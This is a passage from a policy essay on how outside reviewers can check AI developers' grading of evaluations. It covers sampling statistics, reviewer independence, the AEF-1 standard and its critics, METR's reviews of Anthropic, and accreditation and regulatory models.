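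A reviewer can also repeat ordinary work after the evaluator has reported it, which avoids the problem of evaluators taking special care with work they know is a test. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of submissions. The sample would include every organisation at least once per cycle and favour results close to a limit that could disqualify a model. A re-run result outside the original confidence interval would trigger an investigation.

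Investigating every re-run whose score falls outside the original 95% interval would raise too many false alarms if the interval reflects only variation between runs. The re-run's score varies too, so it will fall outside the interval about 17% of the time even when both evaluators have done everything correctly. The false alarm rate would return to 5% if evaluators divided the difference between the two scores by their combined standard uncertainty, as in a zeta score, and investigated only when the result exceeded 1.96 in either direction.

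## Who may act as reviewer: independence, access and accreditation

Re-marking a sample of outputs can lead to a misleading conclusion, even if the arithmetic is correct, when the developer picks the outputs, hires the experts and decides whether anyone sees the result. People usually call a reviewer independent if the reviewer works for a different organisation, but such a reviewer may still depend on the developer for money, data or permission to publish.

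*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by the audit firm BABL AI, lists the five roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance work. The responsible party owns what is being examined, the measurer measures it against criteria, the engaging party commissions the review, the practitioner carries it out, and the intended users rely on the report. One organisation can hold several roles. A developer that grades its own model and then hires a reviewer holds the first three.

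### Who pays and who chooses

A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the customer. METR avoids part of this problem. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens to run them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations are too small and unpredictable to support the whole field. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. A common fund would make each reviewer less dependent on a single developer. But the Forum is the developers' own association, so the reviewers' independence would still depend heavily on who decides which of them get the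 money.

Choosing the reviewer can bias a published result even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose the earlier log of 10,000 outputs has a true pass rate of 56%, and a developer asks five reviewers to re-mark a separate random sample of 200 outputs each. Each estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the highest of the five will be about 2.6 points too high on average. If the developer publishes only that one, the published pass rate will average almost 59%, even though no reviewer has made a mistake or felt any pressure. A public register in which reviewers list each job before starting it would show that four results are missing.

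Staufer and colleagues rated 20 evaluation reports and found that how a developer chose its evaluator was among the least reported information. They propose that evaluators disclose such context in an "audit card" or in extra sections of the documents that developers already publish with a model.

### Who draws the sample and who holds the log

A developer can lower the apparent error rate by choosing which outputs to give the reviewer. In the earlier example with two grading models, a reviewer who received only the outputs on which the models agreed would find errors in about 5% of them instead of 10%. The developer may do this without intending to mislead anyone, for example by setting the disputed outputs aside for its own staff to examine.

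The reviewer should therefore draw the sample, but only after the developer has committed to a final version of the log. The developer can do this by giving the reviewer a hash of the complete log, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. The reviewer then generates the random numbers that select the outputs. After that, the developer can't change the marks on the selected outputs without the reviewer being able to tell.

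A hash of a log doesn't show whether runs were already missing when the developer calculated it. To check for missing runs, the reviewer needs records kept by someone else. If an outside company hosts the model and its usage records show 10,500 runs, the developer has to explain why its log contains only 10,000. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, there is no such outside record, and the reviewer has to rely on the developer's internal systems or on staff who know what happened.

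Staff may be reluctant to talk to reviewers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, reviewers will find it harder to learn about missing runs, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

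### Who may publish

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how a reviewer can be independent in some respects and dependent in others:

| Question | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | Donors, with access and tokens from AI companies |
| Who chose the reviewer? | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who supplied the evidence? | Anthropic, through internal data and staff interviews |
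| Who drew the conclusions? | METR |
| Who controlled publication? | METR published, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public |

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers to speed up. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

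In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He thinks publishing the withheld material would have been worse, both commercially and for safety. Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it marks.

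A review of grading should need fewer redactions than an assessment of how fast a company's research is moving. The main result is a table of four counts that compares the grader's passes and fails with the experts', and these counts reveal no trade secrets or dangerous instructions. A contract could exempt the counts from redaction while still protecting the outputs, although readers would then have to trust the experts' marks without seeing the outputs.

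### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve organisations, most of which evaluate AI systems or study how to evaluate them. In December 2025 it published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist. METR, whose staff helped to write the standard, reports in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that it covers independence, access and transparency.

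AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is being evaluated have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator (Section 2.2), but it only requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest (Section 2.4). For instance, the evaluator must report whether it is partly owned by a competitor of that company, and whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

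In September 2026 the Forum followed this with an open letter about embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with much the same access as its staff. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- Developers must not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings.
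- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence. Developers get a limited time to redact, and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Evaluators are safe from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, when their findings are unflattering.
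- Evaluators get the access that senior employees have for comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The last condition would probably give a reviewer the full log, and the fourth addresses a complaint that auditors have made for years. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) summarises a 2024 workshop where the researcher Deb Raji listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the main barriers to auditing AI. None of the five conditions mentions grading, so an embedded evaluator could meet them all without re-marking a single output.

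The letter's wording on redaction is also loose enough to permit what happened at Anthropic. Details that would help competitors are arguably intellectual property, so a developer could follow the rule and still withhold most of the evidence.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to the Forum's entire claim to independence. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He doubts that passing the money through a charity removes the investor's influence, even if the evaluator is a nonprofit. He asks how readers would react if oil companies and their investors' charities had set up the bodies that inspect oil companies. His test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable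 outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

People involved with the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second critique in December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which makes more specific objections:

- **Employment.** The checklist asks whether staff work for the developer at the same time as they evaluate it. It doesn't ask about a job they left last month, past consulting or a pending job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months.
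- **Ownership.** AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could carry on.
- **Family and donors.** An evaluator could give his shares in a developer to his sister and take money from a charity run by the developer's main investor, and no question in the checklist would bring out either fact.
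- **Future access.** An evaluator who wants the developer to invite him back has a reason to be kind, even if no money changes hands.

Bak-Coleman gives cases that show the employment gap is real. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was a truthful "No". Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told readers more than the question required. METR deserves credit for that, but the question is inadequate, since a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer and disclosed nothing else. He also describes a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, though the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

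Goodfire's case is less clear. Investment from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, would more naturally make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI than too lenient, and the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But for a reader who wants accurate scores, a reviewer who is too harsh is no better than one who is too lenient. Bak-Coleman notes that medical guideline panels let members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote.

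In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a commenter offers a different defence, arguing that expertise is rare, so regulators and the regulated will always share staff, and that critics should point to bad decisions instead of personal connections. The commenter worries more that evaluators may keep quiet for fear of losing access to the models.

Bak-Coleman documents ties but doesn't claim to show that any of them changed a result. He would answer that public trust depends on structure, not good intentions. That is fair when the reviewer's conclusion is a broad judgement about risk that outsiders can't repeat, but grading is easier to check. Suppose a reviewer with ties to the developer re-marks 200 outputs, and a second reviewer without such ties marks the same 200 blind. If they disagree on 14, and the first reviewer is more generous on 12 of these, a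 split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The ties may not be the cause, since the first reviewer may simply be lenient, but anyone using the marks would know to correct them.

This check needs a second reviewer whom the developer didn't choose and who has access to the same outputs. So the objection about future access remains the hardest to answer. In its letter, the Forum demands funding that continues after an unflattering report, but a developer can still invite someone else next time. A contract that grants access for several years, or a regulator that assigns reviewers, would weaken the reviewer's incentive to please the developer.

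### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone is not evidence and examines how the access AI companies have promised can lead to useful results. When checking grading, a reviewer working in the developer's office may read hundreds of transcripts recommended by staff and still have no basis for estimating the error rate. A reviewer who has never visited can estimate it to within a few points from 200 randomly drawn outputs supplied without their marks.

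The outsider, however, has to trust that the 200 came from the complete log and that the developer used the same grader for the published score. A reviewer with more access has to take less on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all developers of leading models. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation instead of one system. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

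Grading reviews would be more useful to readers if they stated their assurance level. A finding that a grader is six points too lenient means less if the reviewer accepted the developer's log without checking it. At AAL-4, the reviewer would have to establish that nobody had forged the log or removed parts of it. The proposal also says that audit findings should lapse when their assumptions stop holding, so a check on a grading model would expire when the provider replaced the model.

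But an audit can provide a high level of assurance without anyone having checked the scores. The levels describe how far an audit relies on the company, and an auditor could investigate a company's security and decision-making in depth while accepting its benchmark scores. Brundage and colleagues come closer to addressing this when they ask auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves rather than only validate those a company has selected. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if audits became routine.

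### What METR re-examined at Anthropic

Published outside reviews of a developer's own measurements are rare. METR has published two, on Anthropic's risk reports, which set out the company's case that its models are safe enough.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of the model, which METR (2026) thought provided little information about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys with poor calibration. METR had access to non-public material from Anthropic for this review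 and also used some from a previous review.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much deeper access. For this review, published in November, METR read a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. The wider assessment took about 11 weeks and also used benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

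The disagreement was about how to report a number close to a limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the two METR reports, compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

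Suppose the estimate of 1.97 had a standard uncertainty of 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there would be a 44% chance that the true factor was above 2. Saying only that the estimate was below 2 would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the reader how uncertain that result was. Nobody outside could have noticed the omission without the private report.

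METR had the most access of these reviewers, but its published criticisms in both reviews concern the developer's argument, specifically the survey, the choice of evidence and the wording of conclusions. They don't mention re-marking a sample of graded outputs. The nearest example of that is OpenZeppelin's check of the answer key to EVMbench, a benchmark OpenAI helped create. The check needed only the tasks and the key, not inside access, so it couldn't show how the grader had applied the key to any model's outputs.

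### Reviewers who compete for customers

Some proposals would create a market of licensed reviewers. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, argues for this approach, as do Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark separately. Fathom calls the reviewers independent verification organisations. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private bodies to check them. A developer that opts in would have to obtain a certificate from one of these bodies and in return would get partial protection from liability. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

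Freedman favours the split because it keeps technical findings separate from political decisions about what to require. Governments also lack the staff and speed to test every model themselves, and competing verifiers have a reason to develop better tests. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges how much the current market varies. Some firms test systems technically, others bring in doctors or insurance adjusters to judge the outputs, and others sell software that organisations use to test their own systems.

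Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares the plan with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an analyst refused the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, as the verifiers would. Strictness would have lost them customers at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl expects verifiers to offer the legal minimum as quickly and cheaply as they can. He adds that some AI customers might not mind, because they don't bear the full consequences if something goes wrong.

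The comparison fits AI risk well, because a bad judgement may not come to light for years, just as only later defaults could test a loan rating. It fits grading less well, because a second expert can re-mark a verifier's sample within days. A regulator that did this for a random selection of each verifier's jobs could catch a lenient verifier long before any disaster.

Scholl considers assigning verifiers to developers at random, a remedy that reformers also discussed for rating agencies, but objects that this removes the competition that was supposed to improve testing. That is true if every verifier gets the same share of the work. A regulator could instead give more assignments to verifiers whose marks had held up best on re-marking, so that they competed on accuracy rather than on pleasing the customer. This would work for grading, where reference marks exist, but not for a verdict such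 as "this model is safe to release". A verifier could grade scrupulously and still be lax about such verdicts.

Brundage and colleagues propose protections against companies shopping for a lenient auditor, including standard contract terms, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people, a likely result if certificates limited liability and nobody checked the certifiers.

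### Accreditation as a chain

Testing laboratories faced the question of who checks the checker long before AI evaluators did. Their answer has three links:

1. A laboratory tests things for customers, such as water for lead. ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what it must do to be competent and impartial.
2. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory against that standard. Its assessors read records, watch staff at work and list the particular tests that the accreditation covers. ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for the accreditation body, which may not sell testing itself.
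3. Accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass recognise each other's accreditations, so a customer abroad can rely on the laboratory's results.

Accreditation also partly answers Scholl. Laboratories pay for their own assessments, as banks paid for ratings, but European Union law allows each member state only one national accreditation body and forbids it to work for profit. A laboratory that finds its accreditor too strict generally can't switch to another. The drawback is that it can't leave a slow or careless accreditor either.

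Much of what ISO/IEC 17025 demands has a direct counterpart in grading:

| Requirement in ISO/IEC 17025 | What an evaluator would do |
|---|---|
| Validate a method the laboratory has devised before using it, for example by measuring its bias on reference materials, and again after a change that affects it | Compare the grader with blind expert marks before publishing scores, and again when the grading model or its instructions change |
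| Identify what contributes to measurement uncertainty, including sampling, and estimate the total | Give a margin that covers the choice of tasks, the repeated attempts and the error in the grader's correction |
| Monitor results continuously and record them so that trends are visible | Use seeds and anchors, and plot the results on a control chart |
| Compare results with those of other laboratories where possible | Take part in proficiency testing |
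| When reporting whether a result meets a limit, state how the uncertainty counts | Decide in advance whether an estimate of 1.97 counts as below a threshold of 2 |

The standard also requires a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality from its ownership, finances and staff relationships, and to remove or reduce them. A job offer during an evaluation would count as such a risk, although AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment would not cover it.

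Accreditation certifies that a laboratory is competent to carry out listed tests. It doesn't certify individual results, since the assessors see only a sample of the work and may not return for a year or two. It also doesn't cover tests outside the list, so an evaluator accredited for multiple-choice science questions could not claim accreditation for grading software agents. Nor does it establish that a test is worth running, since an accredited evaluator could faithfully apply a rubric that rewards the wrong thing.

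AI evaluation has few agreed methods that an accreditor could list. NIST expects its planned draft for an international standard on AI testing to offer a general framework without detailed recommendations on methods. Its newer draft framework, TEVV-Athlon, gives no standard list of tests that every system must pass, because systems and their uses vary too much. Marks (2026) notes this with approval. The lack of agreed methods needn't prevent accreditation, since ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories validate their own. But a laboratory needs something to validate a method against, and no one sells essays with certified marks the way suppliers sell chemists samples with a certified lead content.

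Peer review among accreditors also works only if the accreditors are independent of one another. If they all accept the same weak way of validating a grading model, each will find the others' work satisfactory.

### How a regulator recognises exam boards

Exam boards in England have a regulator, Ofqual, at the top of their system, whereas laboratories have a group of peers. A board needs Ofqual's recognition before it can offer regulated qualifications. To get it, the board must show that it has the staff, money and systems to set and mark exams, and afterwards it must keep to a published set of conditions. Ofqual can issue directions, impose fines and withdraw recognition.

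Like accreditation, recognition applies to the organisation and not to individual marks. The main difference is that the regulator has more power. A board cannot do regulated business without recognition, while laboratories can often still sell tests if they are not accredited. Ofqual can also collect marking data from every board, which made possible the study of 16.4 million marks described earlier. An accreditor sees one laboratory at a time and has no comparable view of the field.

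Ofqual can enforce the independence of individual re-marks. In 2019 it fined AQA £350,000 for letting some examiners review their own marking. AQA was a recognised board with established procedures, but recognition was not enough to prevent this. The rule was specific enough for Ofqual to count the breaches. No AI regulator has an equivalent rule for re-marking a developer's scores.

### Laws and pledges

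Whether a law or promise leads anyone to check scoring depends on its wording. "An independent audit" may mean reading the company's safety policy, testing the model again or re-marking the outputs, and only re-marking examines the original grading.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The companies could keep that promise without the auditor reading any transcripts. Evaluators told NPR that, without uniform rules, the companies have far more power in the relationship than the evaluators do.

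The embedded-evaluator pledges promise more access but are no more specific about grading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed it. A month later, according to CNBC, it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and to whom they would report. OpenAI has since begun to name its assessors, including Goodfire. No regulator enforces these pledges, so a company can narrow or withdraw the access it promised.

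California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, resembles the scheme that Scholl attacks. It would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and developers who chose to take part would gain some protection in lawsuits. Each body would follow its own approved plan, so scoring would be reviewed only if the plan included it. Another California bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 draft create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help with the problem of unknown or conflicted reviewers, but it wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor.

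The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a fairly general expectation that developers give external evaluators "appropriate" access. The EU's AI Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An external evaluator normally runs new tests, and the developer's original marks can remain unexamined, as with any robustness assessment.

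In its disclosure guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and potential sources of error, while withholding details that could enable misuse. A grader's measured bias is one such source of error. But an evaluator who has never measured it can comply by mentioning that grading models make mistakes, without reporting the size or direction of the error.

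A duty to check scoring could be short. It could require the developer to keep the complete log and record a hash of it, let a reviewer it did not choose draw a random sample, and have experts mark that sample blind. The reviewer would publish the four counts and the margin of error, and the developer could redact the outputs but not the counts. For an evaluation like the earlier example, marking about 200 outputs at six minutes each would take one expert about 20 hours.
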